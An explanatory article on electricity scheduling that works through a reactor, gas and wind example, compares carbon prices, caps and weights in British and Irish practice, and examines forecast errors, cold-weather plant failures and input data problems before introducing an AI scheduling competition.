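A modeller has the same choice with a reactor. They can hold it at full power as a hard constraint, let its output vary freely between its limits, or let its output vary but include a cost for the wear this causes.

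### One day, scheduled twice

A small example system has one reactor, one gas plant and some wind farms. The reactor can produce up to 800 MW, has a minimum stable output of 160 MW and costs 10 dollars per megawatt-hour. The gas plant can also produce up to 800 MW, but its minimum is 320 MW, and it costs 50 dollars per megawatt-hour plus 30,000 dollars per start. It is off when the day begins. Wind costs nothing. The day has three eight-hour blocks, and the example leaves out ramp rates and reserve.

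| | Night (MW) | Day (MW) | Evening (MW) | Whole day (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 900 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 31,200 |
| Wind available | 800 | 500 | 100 | 11,200 |
| Flexible reactor: nuclear | 160 | 580 | 800 | 12,320 |
| Flexible reactor: gas | 0 | 320 | 700 | 8,160 |
| Flexible reactor: wind used | 740 | 500 | 100 | 10,720 |
| Fixed reactor: nuclear | 800 | 800 | 800 | 19,200 |
| Fixed reactor: gas | 0 | 320 | 700 | 8,160 |
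| Fixed reactor: wind used | 100 | 280 | 100 | 3,840 |

A flexible reactor can reduce its output to 160 MW at night. Wind could supply all but 100 MW of the demand, so 60 MW of wind goes unused. During the day, wind and the reactor can supply 1,300 MW, which is 100 MW too little, so the gas plant has to start. It can't produce less than 320 MW, so the reactor comes down to 580 MW. In the evening the reactor runs at full power and the gas plant supplies the remaining 700 MW. The schedule costs 561,200 dollars: 123,200 for nuclear output, 408,000 for gas and 30,000 for starting the gas plant.

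If the reactor has to stay at 800 MW, more wind power is curtailed. Curtailment rises from 480 to 7,360 MWh, the nuclear cost rises to 192,000 dollars and the total cost to 630,000. Gas output in each block is the same as in the flexible schedule, so emissions are also the same, at about 2,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the gas plant emits 360 kilograms per megawatt-hour. The extra wind power in the flexible schedule doesn't reduce emissions because it replaces nuclear power, which doesn't emit carbon dioxide either. Judging the schedules by wind output would therefore wrongly suggest that the flexible one is better for the climate.

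The flexible schedule saves 68,800 dollars, which is the cost of 6,880 MWh of nuclear output. But the model includes no cost for changing the reactor's power. If the wear, inspections and extra operating work from the day's power changes cost more than 68,800 dollars, holding the reactor steady is cheaper, and the solver has recommended the wrong schedule even though its arithmetic is correct.

EDF's estimates for its French reactors give a rough idea of this omitted cost. Its figures for valve inspections and generator wear, spread over the 30.9 TWh of modulation in 2024, come to about 1 euro per megawatt-hour, or some 7,000 euros for the day in the example. Its much less certain figure for routine maintenance comes to about 9 euros per megawatt-hour, or 62,000 euros, which would cancel most of the saving. These are fleet averages, and a single deep reduction could cost more or less.

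The price of the fuel matters just as much. If each megawatt-hour the reactor saves will be worth 25 dollars later in the fuel cycle, the saving rises to 172,000 dollars. If the reactor will have fuel left over anyway, the saving is zero, and any wear makes the flexible schedule more expensive.

Stopping the reactor for the night, when wind can meet almost 90 per cent of demand, would leave the system short of power later, because a stopped French reactor must stay off for at least 24 hours, which covers all three blocks. The gas plant would have to start at night to supply the last 100 MW, and its minimum output would displace 220 MW of wind. The system would be 100 MW short during the day and, even with the gas plant at full output, 700 MW short in the evening. At Pramita and O'Sullivan's penalty, the missing 6,400 MWh would cost about 80 million dollars. A model without the 24-hour rule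 could schedule the reactor to be back at full power by the evening and show no shortage.

### Where cost and carbon disagree

Minimising cost and minimising emissions usually favour the same schedule. The merit order, which ranks plants by running cost, goes from wind to nuclear to gas, so a solver that minimises running cost uses gas last even without a carbon price. Gas is also the only one of the three that emits carbon dioxide at the plant. Conflicts arise mainly from start-ups, minimum outputs, ramp rates and reserve, which can make a gas plant run when the merit order alone would leave it off.

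In the daytime block, the system is 100 MW short but the gas plant supplies 320 MW, and the unneeded 220 MW emits about 630 tonnes over the eight hours. A stability rule like the Irish one would have a larger effect. If the gas plant had to run at all times, it would start at night, displace 320 MW of wind, and add $128,000 and about 920 tonnes to the flexible schedule. Ramp rates and reserve have similar effects, because a slow unit has to start before the evening peak and one that provides reserve may have to be running already.

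Start-up costs can determine whether the schedule reduces wear on the gas plant or carbon emissions. In the three-block day, the cost of a start could rise tenfold without changing the schedule, because the system needs the gas plant in the evening. But suppose the plant is already running and the wind picks up enough to replace it for three hours. Keeping it running at its minimum costs 16,000 dollars an hour, or 48,000 dollars in total. Stopping it requires one restart, so at 30,000 dollars a start the solver switches it off.

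If wear has raised the true cost of a start to 60,000 dollars, the plant should stay on. A solver that still uses the old figure will report that shutting it down saves 18,000 dollars, when it actually loses 12,000. Doubling the start-up cost raises the break-even length of a windy spell from just under two hours to just under four, which changes the schedule for every spell between those lengths.

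Staying on for the three hours also emits about 350 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a start costs 60,000 dollars, a carbon price above roughly 35 dollars a tonne would make stopping cheaper again, ignoring the fuel for the restart. The choice therefore depends on both the owner's estimate of wear and the government's carbon price, though neither the owner nor the government schedules the plant.

### A price, a cap and a weight

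Let $C$ be the cost of a schedule before carbon and $E$ its emissions in tonnes. With a carbon price $\pi$, the solver minimises

$$C+\pi E$$

With a cap $\bar{E}$, it minimises $C$ alone, subject to

$$E\le\bar{E}$$

A price on emissions sets the most that is worth spending to avoid one more tonne, but it doesn't limit total emissions. A cap does, though the cost of meeting it can vary.

In the three-block day, no reasonable carbon price reduces emissions, because the system has no cleaner way to meet its demand. At 50 dollars a tonne, both schedules cost about 147,000 dollars more, and the difference between them is still 68,800 dollars. The solver changes the schedule only when the price exceeds about 10,800 dollars a tonne. It then keeps the gas plant off until the evening and leaves 100 MW of daytime demand unserved. The penalty on unserved energy almost entirely determines that threshold.

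A daily cap of 3,000 tonnes would also change nothing, because the schedules emit 2,938. *Modelling and Calibration of Climate-Related Credit Risk Under the Emissions Trading System* (2026) shows that in an emissions market, a cap that does not bind produces a carbon price of zero. If the cap were 2,900 tonnes, the solver would have to start the gas plant an hour late and leave 100 MWh unserved, at a cost of about 1.24 million dollars. When the cap is a hard constraint, a small error in setting it can be very expensive.

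On/off choices create another difference between a carbon price and an emissions cap. Suppose a day has three possible schedules. Schedule A costs 100,000 dollars and emits 500 tonnes, B costs 112,000 and emits 420, and C costs 115,000 and emits 300. The solver picks A if the carbon price is below 75 dollars a tonne and C if it is above 75. It never picks B at any carbon price, but it does under a cap of 450 tonnes.

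A weighted sum of cost and emissions uses the same formula as a carbon price, and the weight has the same unit, dollars per tonne. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025) uses as its weight the auction price of carbon permits in a group of north-eastern US states, starting at 22 dollars per short ton (907 kilograms). A carbon price, however, makes a gas plant's owner pay for each tonne emitted, so the owner raises the plant's offer to match. A weight leaves the owner's costs and offer unchanged, but the system operator ranks the plant as if it cost more, and customers pay for any more expensive plant that runs in its place.

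The effect of a carbon price depends on the available alternatives. *Carbon-aware Market Participation for Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) simulates a building's energy system under different carbon taxes. A tax of 30 dollars a tonne raised the building's daily energy cost by 1.7 per cent, from 653 to 664 dollars, and cut its emissions by 22.5 per cent. That is less than 3 dollars for each tonne avoided. The building had cleaner options at almost the same cost, whereas the system in the three-block example had none.

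### Who sets the weights

In Great Britain, a gas plant pays for its carbon emissions in two ways. First, it needs allowances from the UK Emissions Trading Scheme (UK ETS), which caps emissions across several industries. Modo Energy's *Carbon benefit of batteries in GB* (2026) gives their average price in 2025 as 49 pounds a tonne. The plant also pays a tax called Carbon Price Support, which is 18 pounds a tonne according to ICAP's *UK abolishes Carbon Price Support for power sector*. Together, these add about 24 pounds to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a combined-cycle plant with 55 per cent efficiency.

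Both charges are due to change. Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Parliament in April 2026 that the tax would end in April 2028 because it had "done its job" of driving coal off the grid (Tomlinson, 2026). The UK has also agreed to link its permit market to the EU's, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the target date. Every British gas plant's offer may therefore change twice within four months, even if nobody edits NESO's software.

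Much of the carbon price's original purpose was to move gas ahead of coal in the merit order. A coal plant emits roughly 900 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a carbon price of 67 pounds per tonne raises its cost per megawatt-hour by about 36 pounds more than a combined-cycle gas plant's, which can be enough to reverse their order. Collins (2026) points out in *The debate on the role of carbon pricing in the power sector* that no comparable switch remains now that coal is gone, but argues that a carbon price still helps storage, flexible demand and trade with neighbouring countries.

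The tax also raises bills, because gas plants often set the electricity price for everyone. Energy Systems Catapult, a British research organisation, estimates that customers pay the tax on their electricity 85 per cent of the time, and would pay it only 27 per cent of the time if it applied just to gas-fired output. In his October budget, the chancellor, John Healey, made "first and foremost cheaper energy" the government's priority, with clean power as a means to it, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026).

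Ireland's regulators have ranked the goals of scheduling. SEMO's *Balancing Market Principles Statement* (2026) puts security first, then the output of plants with "priority dispatch" (mainly older or small renewable plants and efficient plants that also supply heat), and then cost. The system operators apply the second goal by giving priority plants artificial negative prices, so the software counts each megawatt-hour it cuts from their output as a cost. The operators will therefore sometimes pay more to avoid curtailing these plants.

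This favours certain plants, which is not the same as favouring low emissions. Ireland has no reactors, but the three-block example can illustrate the difference. An artificial price of 100 dollars per megawatt-hour on curtailed wind would add 688,000 dollars to the apparent advantage of the flexible schedule. The solver would then vary the reactor's output even if the wear cost ten times as much as the fuel saved, and emissions would not fall.

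Irish regulators can also change the start-up costs that the software uses. They have two multipliers for this purpose, one that rises with the notice a unit needs and one that rises with the forecast shortage of energy:

$$\text{cost used}=\text{cost submitted}\times(1+\text{notice factor}\times\text{shortage factor})$$

In EirGrid and SONI's example, a unit that needs eight hours' notice has a notice factor of 0.056. Multiplying this by the shortage factor of 1.35 makes a cold start appear 7.6 per cent more expensive. This is meant to stop the system operators from committing slow plants when traders could still correct the shortage themselves.

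Both factors are currently zero. Bord Gáis Energy, the only company to respond to the regulators' 2025 consultation, said that the market's designers had expected them to be above zero and asked what would have to change. The system operators replied that they would need more available plants and fewer risks to supply. Penalising slow plants would leave them cold for longer, making them slower and less reliable to start. The SEM Committee's *Scheduling and Dispatch Parameters 2026* (2025) kept both factors at zero, and in June 2026 EirGrid and SONI recommended the same for 2027. This is a good model for setting weights because the formula, the objection and the reasons are all public.

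*Consumer-based Carbon Costs* (2025) makes a more radical proposal, in which buyers state what avoiding a tonne of carbon emissions is worth to them and the market takes those values into account. For any given dispatch, the cheapest arrangement assigns the cleanest generation to the buyers who value it most. That assignment alone changes only who gets credit for the clean generation, so emissions fall only if the stated values also change which plants run.

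### NESO's decision on a carbon target

In early 2026 NESO had to decide whether to give carbon a target of its own. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as an instruction to a plant or battery at a higher price than an available alternative. Plant limits or full transmission lines make some skips unavoidable. At a forum in January, NESO proposed a target for reducing the skip rate, and participants asked whether the target should include a carbon measure.

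NESO declined to include carbon. Its director of system operations, Dyke (2026), gave two reasons in *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, a letter to the industry that set a target average skip rate of 30 per cent for January to June. The first is that NESO's licence requires it to operate economically and efficiently, so it chooses units by capability and economic factors "where carbon should already be considered". The second is that NESO has separate measures for running the system without carbon. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum 28 January 2026 Summary and Next Steps* (2026) words the first reason a little differently, with carbon "factored into these prices".

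There is a good case for this approach. If a gas plant's offer price already includes 67 pounds a tonne for carbon, a further weight of 67 pounds would count the same carbon twice. The UK ETS cap also limits what NESO can achieve alone. While the cap binds, a factory or an airline can use any allowance that a power plant doesn't, so a more expensive dispatch may only move the emissions elsewhere. This is less true if the allowance price falls to the auction minimum or if ministers later tighten the cap. Leaving the carbon price to ministers also lets voters hold someone responsible for it.

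The definition of a skip provides another argument, which Dyke doesn't make, against including a carbon target in the same measure. If an operator in NESO's control room chose a cleaner unit over a cheaper one, that choice would count as a skip, so the measure would penalise operators for working towards the target.

Supporters of an explicit target can reply that Dyke's letter relies heavily on the word "should". Plants with less than 20 MW of thermal capacity are generally outside the UK ETS, so the offers of small gas engines may include no permit cost. When Carbon Price Support ends, the carbon cost of a typical combined-cycle plant will fall by about 6.50 pounds per megawatt-hour, although its emissions will do as much damage as before. Skips can also affect emissions, since some of the skipped units are batteries. Modo Energy estimates that NESO's use of batteries for balancing cut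 emissions by 146,000 tonnes in 2025.

The law allows either choice. The *Energy Act 2023* requires NESO to act in the way it considers best to promote net zero, security of supply, and efficiency and economy, without ranking the three. Dyke's letter cites only the duty to be economic and efficient. But the Act defines the net zero objective as enabling the government to meet its carbon budgets and its 2050 target, neither of which limits emissions in a particular half-hour.

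The separate measures are the weaker of NESO's two reasons, because they record what happened without giving an operator a reason to choose a different unit. One compares the carbon intensity of the generation that the market planned with the intensity after NESO's changes. According to NESO (2026), those changes raised it by an average of 11.5 grams per kilowatt-hour in April, 8.6 in May and 15.1 in June, and by 99 grams in the worst half-hour. Another tracks NESO's progress towards being able to run the transmission system entirely on zero-carbon generation. In one half-hour on 1 May, the market's generation mix was 99.9 per cent zero-carbon, and NESO's actions reduced this to 94.8 per cent.

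NESO attributes these increases to actions it takes to keep the system operable, so they come largely from constraints rather than the order in which it accepts offers. A carbon weight would do little to cut emissions from a gas plant that has to run for inertia or voltage, just as no sensible carbon price removes the 920 tonnes that an always-on gas plant adds in the three-block example. These emissions fall when NESO meets the constraint another way, such as through the stability projects it has been bringing into service. A carbon target would be more useful for finding such alternatives than for the skip rate.

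## The data behind a recommendation, and what happens when it is wrong

A solver applies whatever price people put on carbon or wear to numbers supplied by other people and programs, and it treats those numbers as exact. In the three-block day, the schedule depended on 500 MW of daytime wind. The inputs are measurements, forecasts and statements by plant owners. The table describes typical practice at a large US system operator.

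| Input | Source | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | the system operator's models, using weather forecasts and recent demand | hourly, and every few minutes for the next hour or two |
| Wind forecast | the system operator or a specialist company, using weather models and readings from the farms | every 1–6 hours with each new weather forecast, with corrections every few minutes |
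| Plant availability and limits | plant owners | output readings every few seconds, outages when the owner reports them, technical limits perhaps once a year |
| Fuel prices or offers | gas markets and plant owners | daily, with some changes during the day |
| Gas supply | pipeline companies and plant owners | at several booking deadlines a day, with notices of restrictions at any time |
| Network limits | transmission owners | power flows every few seconds, line ratings hourly to seasonally, planned outages days to months ahead |

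The fastest-changing inputs update automatically, but the slowest are updated only when someone remembers to do it. A limit that an engineer entered three years ago looks the same on the screen as one entered this morning.

### How machine learning forecasts demand and wind

A demand model learns from past hours. Each training example pairs what forecasters knew beforehand, such as the predicted temperature, the time, the day of the week and recent demand, with the demand that followed. Training adjusts the model to minimize its errors across all the examples. The model then uses tomorrow's weather forecast to predict tomorrow's demand, so errors in the weather forecast lead to errors in the demand forecast.

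ERCOT, the system operator for about 90 per cent of Texas's electricity demand, uses this approach to forecast how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, both of which older methods handle badly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes both tools. Every hour, they forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. Each forecast is the average of seven models, most of which use decision trees. Averaging partly cancels out the models' individual mistakes.

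A decision tree sorts past hours into groups with questions such as whether the temperature was below minus 10 degrees. It predicts a new hour by taking the average of the group that hour falls into. If the coldest hour in the training data was at minus 12, the tree gives the same answer for minus 12 and minus 20. Averaging hundreds of trees doesn't solve this, because they were all trained on the same winters. ERCOT also runs a neural network that processes sequences, which provides an additional forecast in some extreme weather.

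Wind forecasting starts with a weather model, which predicts wind speed and direction across a grid. A machine-learning model then converts these predictions into megawatts, using each farm's past output to correct for hills, for turbines that shelter one another and for the weather model's regular biases. For the next hour or so, the farm's current output is often the best predictor, so forecasters give it more weight. Errors at different farms partly cancel, so a regional forecast is more accurate than a forecast for a single farm. Wind is still harder to predict than demand, because people keep regular hours and small errors in wind speed become large errors in power.

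If the system operator curtailed a wind farm on windy nights, the training data will show less output than the wind allowed. A model trained on these raw records will predict too little wind power on the next windy night, so forecasters have to replace those readings with estimates of what the farm could have produced.

### What an average error hides

PJM reports its demand forecast errors every month. RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* gives an error of 1.17 per cent for November 2025. *System Operations Report*, by PJM engineers Smith and Kimmel (2026), gives an average error of 1.73 per cent for all hours of January 2026 and 1.87 per cent for the daily peaks. The figures for February are 1.76 and 1.71 per cent. These are good results, but at a demand of 120,000 MW, an error of 1.73 per cent is still about 2,100 MW, the output of two large reactors.

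January also included Winter Storm Fern. PA Environment Daily's *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026) reports that on 27 January PJM forecast peaks of 145,300 MW for the 29th and 148,000 MW for the 30th, both above its winter record of 143,700 MW. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* puts the storm's highest peak at 140,049 MW, on the 29th. The forecast was therefore almost 4 per cent too high for the 29th and more than 5 per cent too high for the 30th. PJM made these forecasts two and three days ahead, which explains part of the difference from the monthly averages.

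A few days like that can go unnoticed in a monthly report, because an error of 5 per cent on three days and 1.4 per cent on the other 28 averages about 1.75 per cent over the month. But those three days may be when the system is closest to running out of power.

The direction of a forecast error also matters, but an average of absolute errors doesn't show it. According to PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM attributed its high forecasts to factors including much milder temperatures than predicted and building closures. PJM had scheduled plants early and held back oil for peaks that were lower than expected. That costs money, whereas a forecast that was too low by the same amount could have left customers without power.

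### One forecast or a range

Suppose the daytime wind forecast in the three-block example is 600 MW instead of 500. Wind and the reactor at full power can then supply exactly the 1,400 MW of demand. Leaving the gas plant off during the day replaces 320 MW of gas with nuclear output that costs 40 dollars less per megawatt-hour, which saves 102,400 dollars over eight hours. It saves no start-up cost, because the plant has to start for the evening anyway. A solver that has only the 600 MW figure will leave the gas plant off.

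Now suppose that wind falls 100 MW short for one hour and the gas plant cannot start in time. At 12,533 dollars per megawatt-hour, the 100 MWh of unserved energy costs about 1.25 million dollars. If $p$ is the chance of that shortfall, leaving the gas plant off pays only if

$$p<\frac{102{,}400}{100\times 12{,}533}\approx 0.08$$

or about 8 per cent. The price in this calculation is the penalty in a research benchmark, the one Pramita and O'Sullivan used, and no one measured it in a real blackout. At 5,000 dollars per megawatt-hour, the threshold would be about 20 per cent.

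The threshold also depends on how long the gas plant takes to start. A cold combined-cycle plant could leave a shortfall of three hours, which raises the cost to almost 3.8 million dollars and lowers the threshold to below 3 per cent. With a simple-cycle turbine that can start within half an hour, the threshold is about 16 per cent. The same forecast can therefore justify keeping a combined-cycle plant on but leaving a simple-cycle turbine off.

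In practice, wind can fall short by any amount in any hour. The saving of 102,400 dollars is worth 8.2 MWh of unserved energy, so leaving the gas plant off pays only if the expected shortfall over the eight hours is smaller than that. Assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve around 600 MW with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Because the plan has no spare capacity, every megawatt of missing wind goes unserved, and the expected shortfall is

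$$8\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 3.2\,\sigma$$

That is below 8.2 MWh only if $\sigma$ is less than about 2.6 MW, and no day-ahead wind forecast of this size is nearly that accurate. If the forecast were 700 MW, leaving 100 MW to spare, the gas plant could stay off with a standard deviation of up to about 58 MW. Knowing the likely size of the forecast error is therefore more useful here than a slightly better central estimate. Extreme errors are also more common in practice than under a normal distribution, which makes the spare capacity even more valuable.

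Forecasters can train a model to estimate a range directly. For a wind forecast $\hat{y}$ and an actual output $y$, they penalise each error by

$$L_q(y,\hat{y})=\begin{cases}q\,(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y\ge\hat{y}\\(1-q)\,(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y<\hat{y}\end{cases}$$

With $q$ at 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and the model learns to forecast the median output. With $q$ at 0.05, each megawatt of missing wind counts 19 times as much as a megawatt of extra wind, so the model learns to give a cautious forecast that actual output should fall below only 5 per cent of the time.

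Separate ranges for each hour don't show whether several bad hours will come in a row, which matters for a plant that takes four hours to start. To estimate that, forecasters run the weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Each run gives one possible version of the whole day, and the scheduler can test a plan against all of them.

MISO, which runs the grid from Manitoba to the Gulf Coast, sets its short-term reserves to cover the 99.7th percentile of forecast risk, according to Power Magazine. If that applied to every hour of the year, conditions would exceed the estimate in about 26 hours. A forecaster can count those hours automatically, but the estimate is still hard to check because, if most of them fall in one storm, they amount to a single test of the model.

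### Plants that fail together

Reserve calculations often treat each plant's breakdowns as independent. If ten gas plants are each unavailable 5 per cent of the time and fail independently, the chance that at least five are out at once is about 1 in 16,000. But suppose severe cold raises each plant's chance of failure to 50 per cent on one day in 50, and the plants are slightly more reliable on other days, so the average is still 5 per cent. The chance of losing five or more is then about 1 in 80, even though a database of average outage rates would look the same in both cases.

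Cold weather strains many plants at once. People use more electricity for heating. Water freezes in the narrow pipes that carry pressure signals to a plant's instruments, and the plant shuts down because its readings are wrong. Gas wells freeze too, which cuts the supply to every plant on the pipeline. If a system operator then cuts power to a district that contains a pipeline compressor station, gas plants further along the pipeline may lose their fuel.

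Most of this happened on a large scale in Winter Storm Elliott, which struck the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. FERC investigated it with NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, and reports that nearly 90,000 MW of generating capacity was out at the same time. That was 13 per cent of the capacity expected in the US part of the eastern grid, according to *FERC Demands Gas Reliability Legislation following “Unprecedented” Gas Outages* by NRDC, a campaign group that takes the figure from the official report.

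Power Magazine reports that 1,702 generating units had 3,565 outages, reductions in output or failed starts, and that 825 of the units burned gas. Freezing caused 31 per cent of these failures and fuel problems 24 per cent, according to Energy Central's account of the official report. Mechanical and electrical faults caused another 41 per cent. Such faults would normally count as independent breakdowns, but the investigators found that they were also associated with subfreezing temperatures.

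The fuel problems began at the wells, where equipment froze and icy roads kept repair crews away. Gas production fell by 16 per cent overall, and by 23 to 54 per cent in the Marcellus and Utica fields of the Appalachian Basin. Better maintenance at gas plants would not have prevented this drop.

Help from neighbouring systems failed for the same reason. LG&E and KU, two utilities under common ownership in Kentucky, cut off customers in rotation for the first time. An order by the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) attributes this to outages at the utilities' own plants, reduced imports and the withdrawal of shared emergency capacity. The last two happened because plants in PJM and the Tennessee Valley Authority's area failed while demand there was rising. A schedule that relies on imports to back up local plants can fail when the same weather hits neighbouring systems.

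### The winter of 2026

The most recent severe winter event with an official account is the cold of January and February 2026, which included Winter Storms Fern and Gianna. FERC and NERC published their findings in September in FERC's *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*. FERC describes the outages as similar in size to those of January 2025 and smaller than those in earlier storms. The gas system held up well, though production fell moderately.

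| Event | Peak unplanned outages or unavailable capacity (MW) | Demand cut by system operators (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 | 23,418 |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 | 5,400 |
| January 2025 storms | 71,022 | none |
| Fern and Gianna, early 2026 | similar to January 2025 | none |

The first three rows come from Power Magazine, and they cover different areas, since Uri mainly hit Texas and the south-central states. The headline of Howland (2026), *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, is right compared with Elliott but not with the winter before. Around 70,000 MW is still lost in severe cold, which suggests that plants still fail together, even though system operators cope better.

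Fern was also an easier test than it might have been, because the storm was not as cold as forecasters had first predicted, schools and businesses that closed used less power, and the Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders. Even so, system operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level. In March, NERC's president called the storm a "near-miss" in *Testimony of James B. Robb* (Robb, 2026). FERC's list of remaining improvements includes better demand forecasts and better communication between the gas and electricity industries.

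A schedule can go out of date quickly. New York's system operator had to order extra units to run shortly after it posted the day-ahead schedule, because the gas system had little flexibility left (NYISO, 2026). Gas restrictions also forced some generators out of service. In the hour of highest demand on 7 February, oil supplied 28 per cent of the state's electricity and gas 26 per cent, so the state relied heavily on plants with fuel stored on site.

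PJM also scheduled some units earlier than usual during Fern. Monitoring Analytics attributes this to uncertainty about gas and to temperatures too low for some units to start or run. Gas traders often sell weekend supplies as one package, so an owner may have to buy several days of gas at once and needs to know beforehand whether the plant will run. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists as a success that no early commitment was needed for a long weekend package during a milder spell from 16 to 21 January. A scheduling program that optimises one day at a time cannot evaluate a gas purchase that covers several days.

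A system operator can automate part of the response to these risks. It can raise the outage rates in its calculations when the forecast temperature drops, group plants by pipeline and test the schedule against the loss of a whole group. MISO has dashboards that track the risk of failed starts and pipeline trouble. It is harder to tell from a dashboard whether a plant has bought its gas or whether oil lorries can reach it. During Fern, according to Robb, NERC's staff held several calls a day with its regional bodies about fuel levels, gas availability and plans to replenish stocks.

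NERC warned in November that transmission and pipeline limits could still cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England during extreme weather in the coming winter (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

### When the system has changed since the training data

A trained model is built on the assumption that the future will resemble its training data. Engineers call the gradual failure of that assumption data drift. A new factory, a price scheme that rewards customers for using less electricity, or a change in how owners maintain their plants can cause it.

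ERCOT (2026) estimates that during Fern, oil and gas operations in Texas used about 4,200 MW less than they otherwise would have, and cryptocurrency miners about 4,100 MW less. Steelworks, data centres and hydrogen plants made smaller reductions. Without these reductions, Monday morning's peak would have been 84,558 MW, almost 9,000 MW higher than it was. A model trained on winters before the miners arrived would have no example of their behaviour. A model trained on Fern could wrongly predict the same drop in the next storm, when the miners may have reasons to keep running.

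Timing within the winter also matters. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026), which covers a cold spell in mid-December 2025, lists modelling demand for the winter's first cold weather as a challenge. Temperatures in that cold spell were lower than forecast, the reverse of what happened during Fern. A fixed correction based on December would have made the January forecasts worse.

Outage rates also change over time. Coal plants had 39.8 TWh more unavailable energy in 2025 than in 2024, and gas plants had 19.1 TWh more, according to NERC figures reported in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026). If the increase lasts, a scheduler that uses an average from several earlier years will hold too little reserve.

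An automatic check can compare the past week's forecast errors with those of previous years and raise an alarm when they grow or become mostly too high or too low. It can also warn that tomorrow's forecast temperature lies outside the range of the training data. But it detects a change in behaviour only after the change has caused errors. People can sometimes learn of a change beforehand. They can call a large customer to ask about tomorrow's plans, and someone who lives in the area may know that the schools are closing. ERCOT believes that engineers have to keep tuning the models because the grid sometimes changes very fast.

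### Stale and mistaken availability data

Elliott also showed how unreliable declared plant limits can be. FERC found that nearly 80 per cent of the generating units that failed did so at temperatures above their own documented minimum. A program that compared each unit's documented minimum with the weather forecast would have missed most of the failures, because the minimums were wrong.

Owners have since improved this information. MISO surveys them every year, and Power Magazine reports that much less capacity now has an unknown cold-weather rating. MISO's additional outages peaked at about 9,000 MW in January 2025, compared with roughly 21,000 MW in both Uri and Elliott. The weather may explain some of that difference.

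The same article describes two failures in Texas in February 2025 involving transformers that connect power plants to the grid. One transformer shut down because the oil in its voltage-regulating equipment was low. The alarm had reached a remote operations centre the day before, but the system did not pass it on for an immediate response. The other transformer had enough oil but shut down because badly calibrated switches on the gauge gave a false reading, and the control system received no warning. In both cases, any scheduling program would have treated the plant as available until it stopped.

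A program can catch a unit that is listed at 400 MW but has not exceeded 370 MW for a month, or one that is scheduled as running while its meter reads zero. Only someone at the plant is likely to know that a pump is noisy or that a temporary wind shield has torn. As owners install more sensors, programs can detect more of these problems. Many plants use electric heating cables to keep their pipes from freezing, and some used to monitor the cables with a single indicator light that could burn out unnoticed. The Tennessee Valley Authority has installed monitoring panels for the cables across its plants, so a fault that workers once had to find on an inspection round can now appear in the control room.

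Ordinary data errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. ERCOT traced most of its unusual market prices to wrong inputs in the program that sets dispatch every few minutes. Its staff use fixed rules to look for such errors, and ERCOT says some could go undetected for more than six months. It is developing a tool that combines machine learning with statistical tests, including the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value is from its average. This test works well for a misplaced decimal point. In a record cold spell, though, many correct values are far from their averages, and a wrong value near its average passes the test. Someone then has to call the plant to find out which readings are correct.

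### Manipulated inputs

A person who wants to mislead a scheduler will choose plausible numbers. In the three-block example, raising the daytime wind forecast from 500 to 600 MW is enough to keep the gas plant off. The 600 MW forecast doesn't look suspicious, because the farms could produce 800 MW the night before. If the gas plant then takes three hours to start, the system falls 300 MWh short, which costs about 3.8 million dollars under the benchmark's penalty.

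Network measurements have a stronger defence. Power flows have to obey physical laws, so a control room can compare thousands of readings and reject those that don't fit. In a simplified linear model, the readings $z$ depend on the state of the network $x$ through

$$z=Hx+e$$

where $H$ describes the network and $e$ is measurement error. The program finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits best and looks for large residuals, $z-H\hat{x}$. A single false reading usually stands out. But an attacker who knows $H$ and controls enough meters can add $a=Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any change they choose. The estimate then moves to $\hat{x}+c$, and the residual is

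$$z+Hc-H(\hat{x}+c)=z-H\hat{x}$$

which is exactly what it was before. The check finds nothing wrong because the false readings agree with one another.

Plant owners may also have a financial reason to mislead. A company with several plants can report a fault at one of them and earn more from the others if the price rises. A market monitor can automatically search for plants that break down suspiciously often when prices are high, but confirming that a valve failed takes maintenance records or a site visit.

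The best automatic defence is a second source that an attacker would have to corrupt separately, such as another company's wind forecast or a meter on a different communications network. When the two disagree, operators can call the wind farm or substation on a known number to find out what the equipment is doing. Regulators have begun to ask about these weaknesses. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days, citing cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" among the risks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

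## How AI produces a schedule, and how good the schedules are

Even when every input is correct, AI still has to turn the forecasts, costs and plant limits into a schedule. Researchers can measure how well it does this by supplying perfect data and comparing its schedule with a solver's. Most recent measurements use the same set of cases, from a competition that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit, ran from November 2025 to March 2026.

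### The competition and its test system

EPRI wanted faster production cost models, which simulate power system scheduling over long periods (EPRI, 2026). These models need so much computing that planners simplify them, which makes the results less accurate. EPRI hoped that AI would let planners include more detail and run many more scenarios.

According to Tang, who entered the competition, contestants received 2,620 solved cases. Each contained 72 hours of data on demand and on wind and solar output, along with a solver's on/off schedule. EPRI then scored the contestants' models on cost and speed, using 504 new cases. An ordinary solver took about 100 seconds per case, and the target was to produce a schedule almost as good in about one second.

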